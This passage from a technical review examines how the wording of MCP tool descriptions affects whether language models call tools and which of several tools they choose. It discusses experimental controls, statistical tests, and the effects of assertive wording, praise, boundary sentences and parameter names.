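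An experimenter who always listed the edited description first would thus find a large advantage for any edit, even a meaningless one. To correct for this, experimenters can run every item twice, once in each order, and average the results. Faghih and colleagues did this with 258 items, which gave 516 test cases. If an edit has no effect, GPT-4.1 should use each copy correctly about 47% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B about 38%, the averages across the two positions.

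Averaging removes the position bias, but the test can still miss weak effects of wording. A model that almost always picks the first tool will change its choice only if the edit is strong enough to outweigh position. A weaker edit might show no effect in a test of two identical tools but still matter in a real list, where the tools differ and the choice may be close.

### Replacing names with random identifiers

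A tool's name can interfere in a similar way. If one server's tool is called `read_file` and another's is called `fs_util_2`, a model may prefer the first regardless of their descriptions. Wang and colleagues replaced every tool name with a random identifier so the names carried no meaning. They also started a new session for each request so the model could not favour a tool just because it had used it earlier.

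This control makes the experiment less realistic. A model that sees only random names has to rely on the descriptions much more than it would in ordinary use, so the experiment may overstate how much descriptions matter when the names are clear. As the experiments on masked names showed, readable names can make up for much of what a description lacks. Faghih and colleagues only added a digit to the original names, which preserves more of the usual information. A cautious experimenter would run both versions, because if rewording a description has an effect only when the names are random, developers with well-named tools have little to gain from it.

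### Supplying the correct earlier steps

Many requests need several calls, and an early mistake can make later calls fail. Suppose a user asks whether it will snow tomorrow where her sister lives. The model must look up the sister's city in the contacts and then call `get_forecast`. If it chooses the wrong tool for the first step, it has no city to pass to `get_forecast`. A simple count would record a failure for both tools, although the description of `get_forecast` may be good.

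Guo and colleagues used teacher forcing to keep errors at one step from affecting later steps. At each step they recorded which tool the model chose, but ran the correct call regardless, so the model always began the next step with the right information. They reported success for both single steps and whole requests, counting a request as successful only if every step succeeded.

The same improvement can look larger when success is measured per request rather than per step. If a request takes three steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole request succeeds about 51% of the time. Raising the rate per step to 85% raises the rate for the whole request to about 61%, a gain of ten points rather than five. Figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same unit.

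Teacher forcing also hides what agents do after a wrong call. Real agents work without it, and they may read the error message and recover, or they may make more mistakes. Guo and colleagues therefore turned teacher forcing off when they tested agents with more than 150 tools, and ran whatever calls the agents chose.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

Agarwal and colleagues ran a set of models 20 times on the same requests without altering anything between runs. Depending on the model, 10% to 22% of outcomes changed at least once. Researchers studying wording therefore need to test whether the effect they measure exceeds this kind of variation.

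The run with Qwen3-Next shows how such a test works. With the original descriptions, the model completed 36 of the 231 MCP-Universe tasks, or 15.6%. With the rewritten ones, it completed 49, or 21.2%. The net gain is 13 tasks, but this does not reveal how many outcomes changed. For illustration, suppose the new descriptions gained 22 tasks and lost 9:

| | Success with new descriptions | Failure with new descriptions |
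| --- | --- | --- |
| **Success with old descriptions** | 27 | 9 |
| **Failure with old descriptions** | 22 | 173 |

McNemar's test, which Hasan and colleagues used, considers only the tasks whose outcome changed. There are 31 of them here. If the wording made no difference, gains and losses should be about equally common, with 15 or 16 of each. The test measures how far the actual split departs from this:

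```
(gained − lost)² / (gained + lost) = (22 − 9)² / (22 + 9) = 169 / 31 ≈ 5.45
```

A value at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That matches the probability of 0.02 that Hasan and colleagues report, so the invented split is probably close to the real one. An exact calculation gives about 3%, which is the chance that 31 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly.

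Pairing the tasks makes a big difference. Treating the totals, 36 and 49, as results from two unrelated groups of tasks would give a probability of about 12%, which most researchers would not regard as good evidence. Only this unpaired comparison is possible for the three models whose earlier results came from another study, because that study published totals and not the outcome of each task. The number of losses matters too. With 40 tasks gained and 27 lost, the net gain would still be 13, but McNemar's test would give a probability of about 11%. It would look as if the main change was in which tasks succeeded, with perhaps a slight improvement overall.

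Hasan and colleagues cite their test in support of a median gain of 5.85 points across all four models, but strictly it supports only the 5.6-point gain for Qwen3-Next. The test may slightly overstate the evidence even for that gain, because it assumes that the tasks are independent. The 231 tasks share 18 servers, so one helpful sentence about a popular tool could turn several failures into successes, and the test would count each as a separate piece of evidence.

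### Other explanations for a gain

A statistical test can show that the new text worked better, but not which property was responsible. Length is an obvious candidate, because rewritten descriptions are usually longer and Gong and colleagues found that even unrelated text can reduce unneeded calls somewhat. Wang and colleagues tried to keep their improved descriptions close to the originals in length. Another option is to add irrelevant text to the original until the two are equally long.

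Qualities of a description are also hard to change one at a time. Wang and colleagues point out that adding a missing explanation of a parameter makes a description more complete, but may also make it more accurate by correcting a misunderstanding. A table that lists separate gains for completeness and accuracy therefore makes their effects look more separable than they are.

In other cases the rewriting adds facts. Hasan and colleagues ran tools by hand on tasks that should succeed and tasks that should fail, and gave the records to the model that wrote the new descriptions. They found, for instance, that a tool for share prices returns nothing if the start and end dates are the same. A description that includes this fact may well prevent failed calls, but a developer could not get that improvement just by rewording the original description.

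The hardest confound to rule out is that models may favour text written by models. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the new descriptions and was one of the three graders. The median score for every component rose from between 1 and 2 to nearly 5. GPT-4.1 mini worked from the same scheme that the graders applied, so the higher scores mainly show that it followed instructions. They are weak evidence that the descriptions became clearer and no evidence that they became more accurate.

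The tasks in MCP-Universe are a better test because automatic checks decide whether they succeed. But the agents that read the descriptions are language models too, and they may find another model's phrasing easier to follow. Researchers could test this by having people write competing descriptions from the same facts, or by having a model reword the originals without adding anything, so that any gain would have to come from style. Faghih and colleagues offer slight evidence against a strong preference of this kind. When they had GPT-4o shorten descriptions, Qwen2.5-7B tended to use the shortened versions less than the originals, so any preference for a model's writing was evidently too weak to make up for the shorter length.

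## Does wording change whether a tool is called?

Wording strongly affects whether some models call a tool. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a molecule in chemical notation and asked how many of its atoms were not hydrogen. The model had a tool that returns this number. Under four wordings of the question, it called the tool and answered correctly. Under a fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms in prose, reached its output limit and got the answer wrong. When the researchers put the tool's report in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five wordings, so it could use the number even under the wording where it had failed to call the tool.

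### Separating the decision from the tool's answer

The study tested whether tools make comparisons between models more stable. Before the runs, the researchers predicted that tools would halve the effect of wording on the gap between any two models, but for many pairs the effect grew.

Six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters answered questions in five domains: 504 on molecules, 504 on graphs (small networks of points and lines), 361 on written music, 500 on financial tables and 336 on mathematics. Each domain had five wordings of the instruction, which differed in the order of their parts and in the closing request, such as "Reply with a single letter". None mentioned tools. The tool description came before the question and stayed the same.

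An accuracy score cannot show where a wording had its effect. A model with tools writes more before it answers, decides whether to make a call, and reads a report if it makes one. The researchers therefore ran the same questions under several conditions:

- **No tools:** the model answers at once, or reasons in writing first.
- **Tools:** the model can write a line that calls a tool, and a program adds the tool's report to the text.
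- **Empty tools:** the description and procedure are the same, but every tool returns "no information".
- **Supplied report:** the prompt already contains the tool's report, and there is nothing to call.
- **Forced call:** the software refuses the model's first attempt to answer without a call.
- **Native interface:** the tools reach the model in its own tool-calling format instead of as plain text.

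With the report supplied, no model's accuracy varied by more than 6 points across wordings in the three multiple-choice domains (molecules, graphs and music). With tools, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on graphs varied by 24 points. In molecules, models that made a call were right 97% to 100% of the time whatever the wording, and about 94% of the variation in the gaps between models was associated with changes in their call rates. The wording mostly affected whether a model made a call. On tables and mathematics, under 10% of that variation was associated with call rates. The tools there return values that the model still has to combine, so making a call does much less to determine whether the answer is right.

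Wording sometimes changed the call rate greatly. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool in nearly every graph episode under one wording and in fewer than a third under another. Qwen2.5-72B, an older and much larger model that the researchers added to the main six, called a tool in at most 3% of episodes when the instruction asked for only the option letter, and in at least 61% under the other four wordings. When the researchers removed the format request, it called a tool every time. Perhaps the model interpreted the request for only a letter as excluding tool calls.

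No single wording was bad for every model, and the ranking of the five wordings by call rate was almost unrelated from one model to the next. Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters or more made calls under nearly every wording, so wording may have a smaller effect on stronger recent models. However, it did affect Qwen2.5-72B, despite that model's size.

### Three descriptions of the same tools

Those results concern the wording of the question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also changed the tool description for three of the models. The table gives average call rates under the original description (A) and two alternatives (B and C).

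| Domain and model | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphs, Qwen3-8B | 81% | 96% | 92% |
| Graphs, Phi-4 | 45% | 92% | 77% |
| Graphs, Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 87% | 87% |
| Molecules, Qwen3-8B | 84% | 97% | 88% |
| Molecules, Phi-4 | 50% | 94% | 64% |
| Molecules, Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 100% | 98% |

With the same tools and questions, Microsoft's Phi-4 made calls about twice as often under B as under A. The models' call rates also varied less with the wording of the question under B. In molecules, that wording moved call rates by 22 to 43 points under A and by at most 7 under B.

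The paper prints only description A. For graphs, it opens with "Tools are available that read the graph for you", explains how to write a call, describes each tool in a few words and sets a limit of six calls. It permits calls but doesn't include guidance on when to make one. Description B may have added that guidance, explained the format better or been longer. The experiment is good evidence that a description can double a model's call rate, but it doesn't show which words cause the increase.

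Moving description A into the system message also changed the call rate under at least one wording by 24 to 51 points, depending on the model and domain. Qwen3-8B improved, making a call in every molecule episode, but the range of Llama-3.1-8B's call rate across wordings grew from 22 points to 52.

All of these figures come from the plain-text setup, in which the model had to follow a call format it first saw in the prompt. Most applications use the native interface, whose format the model learned in training. Wording probably has a smaller effect there, since all three models tested with that interface made a call in every molecule episode under every wording. But on other tasks the native call rate still varied with the wording, from 28% to 90% for Mistral-Small-24B on financial tables and from 24% to 84% for Qwen3-8B on mathematics.

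### From call rate to accuracy

A higher call rate is useful only if the calls improve the answers. Let *c* be the call rate, *a1* the accuracy in episodes with a call and *a0* the accuracy in episodes without one. A share *c* of the episodes has accuracy *a1* and the remaining share, 1 − *c*, has accuracy *a0*, so:

```
accuracy = c × a1 + (1 − c) × a0
         = a0 + c × (a1 − a0)
```

Phi-4's call rates show how much depends on the difference in brackets. Suppose Phi-4 is right 98% of the time with a call and 87% without one on graphs, and 98% and 52% on molecules. These four accuracies are illustrative, but they make the first row match the overall accuracies the study measured under description A, 0.92 and 0.75.

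| Description | Graphs: call rate | Graphs: accuracy | Molecules: call rate | Molecules: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.45 | 0.87 + 0.45 × 0.11 = 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.52 + 0.50 × 0.46 = 0.75 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.87 + 0.92 × 0.11 = 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.52 + 0.94 × 0.46 = 0.95 |
| C | 0.77 | 0.87 + 0.77 × 0.11 = 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.52 + 0.64 × 0.46 = 0.81 |

Going from A to B raises the call rate by almost the same amount in both domains. But accuracy rises by only 5 points on graphs, where Phi-4 does well without help, compared with 20 points on molecules, where it does not. If *a1* and *a0* were equal, doubling the call rate would not change accuracy.

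The formula holds for any set of episodes, but *a1* − *a0* does not measure how much a call helps. The model chooses when to call a tool, so the two accuracies are measured on different questions. A model that calls tools mainly on hard questions can have a low *a1* even if every call helps. The table also assumes that *a1* and *a0* stay fixed as the call rate rises. But the extra calls under description B are on questions that the model used to answer without a tool, and those may be easier than the rest.

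Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, tested agents that can operate a computer by clicking on the screen or by calling tools. In a word processor, one agent succeeded on 42% of the tasks where it called a tool and 82% of those where it didn't. This 40-point gap overstates the effect of tools. When the researchers compared runs with and without tools on the same set of tasks, accuracy fell by only 6 points, from 51.3% to 45.2%. They attribute the larger gap to harder tasks and badly chosen arguments.

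The causal evidence is stronger for molecules, because Modrzejewski and Radzikowski intervened by replacing half of the tools' reports with wrong ones. The models called tools as often as before, but having tools no longer increased the effect of wording on comparisons. The formula predicts this result if calls matter through the information they return.

### Counting missed and needless calls

A call rate doesn't show whether a model called the tool on the right requests. To find out, researchers have to test each request with and without the tool. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Call or Not to Call* with seven models, two tools (web search and a calculator) and six sets of tasks. Each model answered once without the tool, once with a required call, and once when it could choose whether to call.

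One set of tasks asked for a paragraph about each of 500 people, products and other names from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o then split each answer into claims and checked them on the web. The score is the share of claims that were correct. In the table, the last column uses the better result from the two compulsory conditions for each request. Percentages are call rates.

| Model | Never calls | Always calls | Model decides | Best choice each time |
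| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

The researchers deliberately kept the tool description short and general. Gemma's version was "Use this when you need up-to-date or factual information you don't have." With a search tool that did the same job for every model, Mistral never made a call and Llama always did, so no description could be right for both.

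GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the requests, close to the ideal 39%, but scored no better than it did without the tool. It must often have searched for the wrong requests, making both missed calls and needless calls, which nearly cancelled out in the call rate. The ideal score of 0.94 is somewhat inflated because it is calculated by taking the higher of two scores after the fact, and each score contains some luck, so no model could reach it by judgment alone.

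### Missed calls

A description that merely permits calls can leave many of them unmade. In *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, Paipuru (2026) instead ordered an agent to call CodeCompass, an MCP tool that lists the files connected to a given file in a program. The agent was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the 30 tasks were changes to a web application of about 3,500 lines. The prompt told the agent to call the tool before editing anything, and the tool description included the instruction "Use this before editing any file to discover non-obvious architectural dependencies."

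In 51 of the 88 trials (58%), the agent never called it. What decided the matter was the kind of task:

| How the agent could find the files it needed | Trials with a call | Needed files opened, tool offered | Needed files opened, no such tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By searching for words in the request | 6 of 27 | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| By following a chain of imports | 0 of 30 | 76.4% | 79.7% |
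| Only through hidden dependencies | 31 of 31 | 99.4% | 76.2% |

The 58% counts every time the agent disobeyed the instruction to call the tool, so it is not a rate of missed calls. When a keyword search would find the files, the agent had little need of the tool. The skipped calls on the import tasks look more like real misses, because the agent overlooked about a quarter of the files it needed and the tool is designed to show import connections. Nobody measured how well the agent would have done on those tasks if it had called the tool.

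Paipuru also reports that the agent opened 99.5% of the needed files in trials with a call and 80.2% in trials without one. The difference is *a1* − *a0* again, and it compares different tasks, because every trial without a call came from the first two groups of tasks. The bottom row of the table is much better evidence because it compares the same tasks with and without the tool available. In that comparison, the tool added 23 points.

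Rewording the prompt had a modest effect. On the tasks with hidden dependencies, the agent made a call in 30 of 35 trials under an earlier prompt, and in all 31 after Paipuru moved the instruction into a mandatory checklist at the end. A difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in twenty, and the evidence is weaker still because the trials were repeated runs of the same ten tasks. The task mattered far more than the checklist. Under the earlier prompt, the agent made a call in 86% of the trials with hidden dependencies and in none of those with import chains.

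The agents that Fan and colleagues studied had no such order, and they used their tools even less. The researchers ran two versions of the same small Qwen model on the 309 tasks of OSWorld-MCP, with up to 18 tool definitions in the prompt at a time. A tool could help with 230 of the tasks. The version that reasons before acting called one on 55 tasks, and the version that does not reason called one on 32. For the video player VLC, tools could help with 16 of 17 tasks, but neither version ever called one. Many of the cases where an agent didn't call a helpful tool were not errors, because an agent that can click on a menu doesn't strictly need a tool. But offering the tools still affected accuracy, raising it by 4.0 points for the reasoning version and lowering it by 5.9 points for the other.

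Fan and colleagues then added tool documentation to the prompt. Calls to the documented tools tripled, but accuracy did not change. Rewarding the model for tool calls during training raised the share of spreadsheet tasks with a call from 3% to 33%, but again there was no gain on tasks outside the training set. In the formula, *c* rose while *a1* − *a0* stayed near zero.

This was because the additional calls often ran without achieving anything. None of the 23 find-and-replace calls or 16 format conversions had the intended effect. The server reported success even when a search pattern matched nothing. Wording that prompts a model to call a tool fixes a missed call only if the model can also write the call correctly.

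### Needless calls

Some needless calls only waste time and money. In the test of 500 names, forcing GPT-OSS-120B to search the web left its answer in the same broad band of accuracy for 58% of the requests. Other needless calls make the answer worse, as happened with 48 of the 150 requests that the model had answered well without searching.

In a more extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator on 97% of a set of word problems with large numbers and got 2% of the problems right. Wu and colleagues worked out that it would get 14% right if it kept only its earliest calls, on up to a fifth of the problems, and answered the others unaided. The calculator was free, exact and relevant, but the model used it so badly that most of its calls were worse than making no call.

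Another change to the tool description was meant to reduce needless searches. The new text gave the price of each search, a total budget of $10,000 and a running count of the calls so far, and one version also stated how many calls remained. Although this is about as clear as a description can be, the models responded unevenly, sometimes in the wrong direction, and often went over budget.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found another kind of needless call. When every tool returned "no information", four of the six models made all six allowed calls in 17% to 68% of the episodes on financial tables. In music, the tool for identifying a key was right on only 63% of the questions, and offering tools lowered accuracy on those questions by 4 to 10 points.

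The comparison of descriptions did not test whether wording causes unnecessary tool calls. Every graph and molecule question could be answered with a tool, whereas BFCL includes items where no tool fits. Description B might make Phi-4 call a graph tool for an unrelated question, and the experiment would not have shown this.

### Strong wording and newer models

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that forceful wording written to stop older models from missing tool calls may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 call tools too often, because these models respond more strongly to the system prompt. The guide suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". It also says that "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes too many calls, and recommends replacing general defaults to a tool with a statement of when the tool would help.

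These are two different repairs. Taking out "CRITICAL" and "MUST" removes emphasis and leaves the condition after "when" intact. Replacing a general default adds a condition that was missing, which gives the model some way to tell a useful call from a needless one. (Emphasis may also affect which of several rival tools a model picks, which is a separate matter.)

The guide doesn't report how often each of these wordings leads to a tool call, and its advice is about the developer's system prompt. That advice probably applies to tool descriptions too, since Anthropic's software puts tool definitions into the same prompt, but this is an inference.

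The tendency to call tools does not rise or fall steadily from one model to the next. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, this model, which is later than Opus 4.6, prefers reasoning to tool calls, and the company says this gives better results in most cases. For developers who want more calls, Anthropic recommends a higher effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into a response, or a clear explanation of why and how to use the tool. It also tells developers to treat advice about a named model as tested only on that model, and to retest it before applying it to another. A "MUST" that fixed missed calls on an old model may therefore cause needless calls on Opus 4.6, and a developer who deletes it may then find that Opus 4.8 no longer searches.

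## Does wording change which tool is chosen?

When two tools can do the same job, a single sentence in one description can determine which one a model uses. The largest effects come from the two-tool experiment described in the section on measurement. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results and extends the work to 17 models.

### One tool, two descriptions

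The researchers offered each model two copies of the same tool and edited the description of only one copy. A copy's correct usage rate is the share of test cases in which the model calls it and gets the arguments right every time. The two rates can add up to more than 100%, because a case in which the model calls both copies correctly counts towards both rates.

Adding one assertive sentence, similar to "Always use this tool first", led GPT-4.1 to use the edited copy correctly about 7.5 times as often as the original, and Qwen2.5-7B about 7.8 times as often. If a model uses one copy correctly in 80% of cases and never uses both, a ratio of 7.5 to 1 means about 71% for the edited copy and 9% for the original. Combining several kinds of edit in one description raised the ratio above 10 to 1.

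Other edits had smaller effects. These edits included claiming that the tool is actively maintained, adding a usage example, naming a famous company, and changing the description's length. The maintenance claim still made models noticeably more likely to choose the tool, even though it has no bearing on what the tool returns.

The edited copy gained its extra use almost entirely at the expense of the original, while the share of cases with at least one correct call stayed about the same. If the new sentence had helped the models understand the tool, they should also have filled in the arguments better, which would have raised that share. The experiment therefore measures the models' preference between the two descriptions rather than their understanding of the tool.

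Faghih and colleagues tested the most effective edit of each kind against the others on 17 models. Assertive wording and combined edits worked best overall, and maintenance claims worked especially well on proprietary models. Larger models and models trained to reason before answering were still susceptible.

Following the assertive sentence is reasonable when the tools are otherwise identical. A person choosing between two identical screwdrivers would probably pick the one labelled "use this one". The experiment shows that a sentence with almost no information can determine which of two equivalent tools a model chooses. Whether it can also make a model choose a worse tool depends on how obvious the difference between the tools is.

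### What an informative description gains

Wang and colleagues tested more useful properties of a description. For ten types of MCP server, they had a language model write versions of the description that did well or badly on one quality at a time, while the code stayed the same. GPT-4o mini then chose a tool for 100 requests per server type. The requests had ten levels of detail, from "Read file." to a request that gave the file's full path and the reason for reading it.

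| Quality | Chosen, good version | Chosen, poor version | Difference in points | Brief requests | Moderate requests | Detailed requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | +11.6 | +14.2 | +11.1 | +9.5 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | +8.8 | +6.3 | +10.1 | +10.0 |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | +5.9 | +3.6 | +5.8 | +8.3 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | +1.5 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +2.0 |

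Functionality means a clear statement of what the tool does and when to call it. A good statement nearly tripled the rate at which the model chose the tool. The rates look low because the versions seem to have competed with each other. All eight rates add up to 89.4%, as they would if the model picked one version most of the time and none in about a tenth of cases.

The last three columns make intuitive sense, because a request like "Read file." has little to match except the tool's purpose, so a clear purpose matters most. A request that gives a path and a reason can also match details about parameters and outputs, and the effect of completeness more than doubles. Even for these detailed requests, completeness has a smaller effect than accuracy or functionality, although Wang and colleagues call it critical.

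GPT-4o mini never saw the code, so it could not check whether a description was accurate. It must have preferred the accurate descriptions because of some other difference it could see. Perhaps they explained the parameters more precisely or fitted the schema better. A false description with the same qualities might have done equally well.

The evidence that concise wording makes a tool more likely to be chosen is weak. The model chose the concise versions for 106 of 1,000 requests and the cluttered ones for 91. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but an ordinary test on those counts shows that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

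Wang and colleagues also describe the lost selections as failures, but every version ran the same code, so the choice made no difference to the user.

### Five servers for the same job

In a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues collected ten groups of five real MCP servers with similar functions, such as databases, calendars or cloud storage. In each group, they rewrote one server's description to meet their standard and left the other four unchanged. They gave GPT-4o mini all five at once, with random identifiers in place of the tools' names.

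It chose the rewritten server for 72% of the 1,000 requests. This ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems, and fell from 78% on brief requests to 68% on detailed ones. The four rivals averaged 7% each, so it chose the rewritten server about 10 times as often as a typical rival. Faghih and colleagues got a similar ratio by combining edits. The models and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a developer who wants more calls may do as well by explaining the tool as by promoting it.

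The paper describes the 72% as a 260% increase over a baseline of 20%, which is just an even split among five servers. Nobody measured how often the model chose the same server before the rewrite, and models seldom split their choices evenly. *BiasBusters* offered seven models five equivalent services for each of ten jobs, and between 25% and 37% of a model's choices would have had to go to a different service to make the split even. The true gain is smaller than 52 points if the model already chose the rewritten servers more than 20% of the time, and larger if it chose them less often than that.

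Both experiments used only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Their percentages say little about how a current model would choose.

### Do newer models behave the same way?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the effects persist. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five recent models on five tasks, including sending an email and getting the weather. They offered the models several tools that could all do the job and differed in only one part of their definitions. When that part was the description, some descriptions briefly stated what the tool does, and others also explained its parameters or return values.

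To separate the effect of the text from the effect of position, they fitted this model to the choices:

```
P(tool i) = exp(β·xᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ + γⱼ)
```

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if tool *i* has the fuller description and 0 if it has the brief one, and *γᵢ* is the advantage of its place in the list. The number *β* measures how much the fuller description helps. Between two tools in equally good positions, the odds in favour of the fuller description are exp(*β*) to 1. On the weather task, the estimates were:

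| Model | β | Odds for the fuller description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.02 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.72 | 5.6 to 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.73 | 5.6 to 1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 1.80 | 6.0 to 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.49 | 12 to 1 |

Across all tasks, 21 of the 30 estimates were clearly different from zero, and all 21 favoured the fuller description. The weather figures may be too high because Li and colleagues kept the rest of the definition in its less common form. The tool's one parameter was therefore called `input`, which needs explaining more than `location` does. On the email task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no preference between the two descriptions.

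Changes to the input schema had larger effects than changes to the description. When two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient parameter, the models chose the tool with `recipient_id` over the one with `to` in 1% to 10% of cases. When `receiver` replaced `recipient_id`, that rose to 35% to 51%. The models probably took `recipient_id` to mean an internal identifier, which the user had not supplied. A better description may therefore do little to get a tool chosen if its parameter names suggest that it needs information the user has not supplied.

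In *Advertising to Agents*, Haochuan Wang (2026) tested praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Like assertive wording, praise adds no information about what a tool does. Wang preregistered the hypotheses and analysis for the main study. Two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, had to choose between two tools. Wang used filler text to even out the lengths of the descriptions and ran each pair in both orders.

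Combining four kinds of praise in a tool's description raised the share of trials in which the model picked that tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. For these two models, a checkable fact, such as the resolution of the forecast grid, was about as effective as a single superlative.

Models differed more in an earlier, exploratory study, where they chose between a sales-heavy description and a neutral one. DeepSeek-V3 chose the sales-heavy version 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 68% of the time. No single kind of praise affected Claude's choices. The sales text in that study was longer and included words that hinted at better performance, so these percentages are weaker evidence about the effect of praise alone than the preregistered result is.

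### Tools that overlap

In most of these experiments, every candidate tool could serve the request, but real collections of tools are messier. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools or agents that are reasonable on their own make a system less effective when present together. The symptoms include longer action sequences, higher costs and failed tasks.

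Its main example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several agents share the work. The system can already reach the code-hosting site GitHub through a web browser or the command line. If a developer adds GitHub's MCP server, every GitHub task has three possible routes. These routes are not interchangeable halfway through a task, because switching code branches in the browser does not switch them in the terminal. The agents could still get in each other's way even if all three routes had accurate descriptions.

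Tools overlap most visibly in their names. Microsoft examined 1,470 MCP servers and found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The most common shared name was `search`, which appeared on 32 servers. When an application connects to two of those servers, OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error, while Claude Code adds a prefix to each name.

A prefix lets the application run the right function, but it does little to help the model choose between functions. The same survey found web-search tools called `web_search`, `websearch`, `search_web`, `google_search` and `ai_web_search`, among others. These names are all unique, but a model could hardly use them to tell the tools apart.

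Descriptions often fail in the same way. Each one can be true, and even clear, without mentioning the thing that separates its tool from the next one. Consider two search tools:

```
web_search:  Searches online sources and returns the most relevant results.
news_search: Searches online articles and returns the most relevant results.
```

Suppose that `web_search` uses an index that updates once a week, and that `news_search` covers only the past 30 days. Neither description is false, but if a user asks what the central bank decided this morning, both tools seem to fit, and only `news_search` can find the answer. `web_search` will return something about an earlier decision, without an error.

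One more sentence in each description draws the boundary:

```
web_search:  Searches online sources and returns the most relevant results.
             Refreshed weekly, so it misses events of the past few days.
news_search: Searches online articles and returns the most relevant results.
             Covers only news from the past 30 days.
```

The table gives the chance that a model picks the wrong tool under three sets of descriptions. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why stating a tool's limits in its description is such a different fix from praising the tool.

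| Request | Right tool | Original text | Boundary sentences added | "Always use this tool first" added to `web_search` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did the central bank decide this morning? | `news_search` | 55% | 8% | 90% |
| How does a central bank set interest rates? | `web_search` | 40% | 5% | 8% |
| Average | | 47.5% | 6.5% | 49% |

The boundary sentences reduce both errors because they make the choice depend on the request. The assertive sentence makes the model more likely to choose `web_search` whatever the request. It corrects most of the errors on background questions but causes errors on most of the questions about this morning, so the average error rate hardly changes. A developer who tested only background questions would see errors fall from 40% to 8% and conclude that the sentence worked.

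To write the ideal boundary between two tools, a person has to know about both. An application developer can see the whole list and could write "for events of the past few days, use `news_search`". An MCP server developer usually doesn't know which other tools the model will have, and naming one that is absent could lead the model to look for it. The server developer can still state the tool's own limits, as in the example. The survey by Hasan and colleagues showed that most developers leave these limits out, and Wang and colleagues counted 1,137 cases of unclear boundaries.

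### Do models notice the limits?

Models seem to be good at taking a tool's stated limits into account when a request plainly falls outside them. Li and colleagues wrote requests to send an email with a copy to a second person, which only one tool's schema allowed. All five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. Haochuan Wang found that GPT-5.4 nano and mini never picked a tool whose stated region or language ruled it out, however much praise its description contained. On that evidence, calling a Europe-only weather tool world-class would not get it chosen for a request about Nairobi.

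Praise did change which tool the models chose when the tool's limit was a number too small for the task. It raised nano's picks of that tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. In one test case, the task needed 15 sources, and the models chose between a web-search tool that returned at most 5 results and one that returned up to 20. Praising the weaker tool raised nano's wrong picks from 8% to 68% and mini's from 0% to 43%.

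Nano did worst with file sizes. The request involved a 300 MB file, and one tool accepted files up to 5 MB while the other accepted up to 2 GB. Nano picked the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. The task may have been so hard because a model has to convert units to compare 300 MB with 2 GB. When the request was to email 120 people and the tools had limits of 3 and 500 recipients, nano picked the wrong tool only 20% of the time with praise. Wang points out that six applications are too few to establish the cause, but writing a limit in the units that users' requests contain takes no extra effort.

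Moving the limit out of the prose and into a separate labelled field also helped nano. These are the shares of trials in which it chose the capable tool, across four applications with numeric limits:

| Where the limit appears | No praise | Praise on the weaker tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a sentence | 84% | 49% |
| In a separate field | 88% | 75% |

Without praise, nano did nearly as well when the limit was in an ordinary sentence as when it was in a field. The field helped nano mainly when praise surrounded the limit. It did not help mini, which always chose correctly without praise. With praise, mini chose correctly 79% of the time when the limit was in a sentence and 75% when it was in a field. Of the two changes, only removing the praise helped both models.

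In the exploratory study, a "Sponsored" label on the promoted tool reduced picks of that tool more than a warning in the system prompt did for most of the five models. The label lowered picks by 26 to 34 points in four models and had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3. The warning, which said that some tools were commercial partners, made a clear difference only to Claude Sonnet 4.6, lowering its picks by 12 points.

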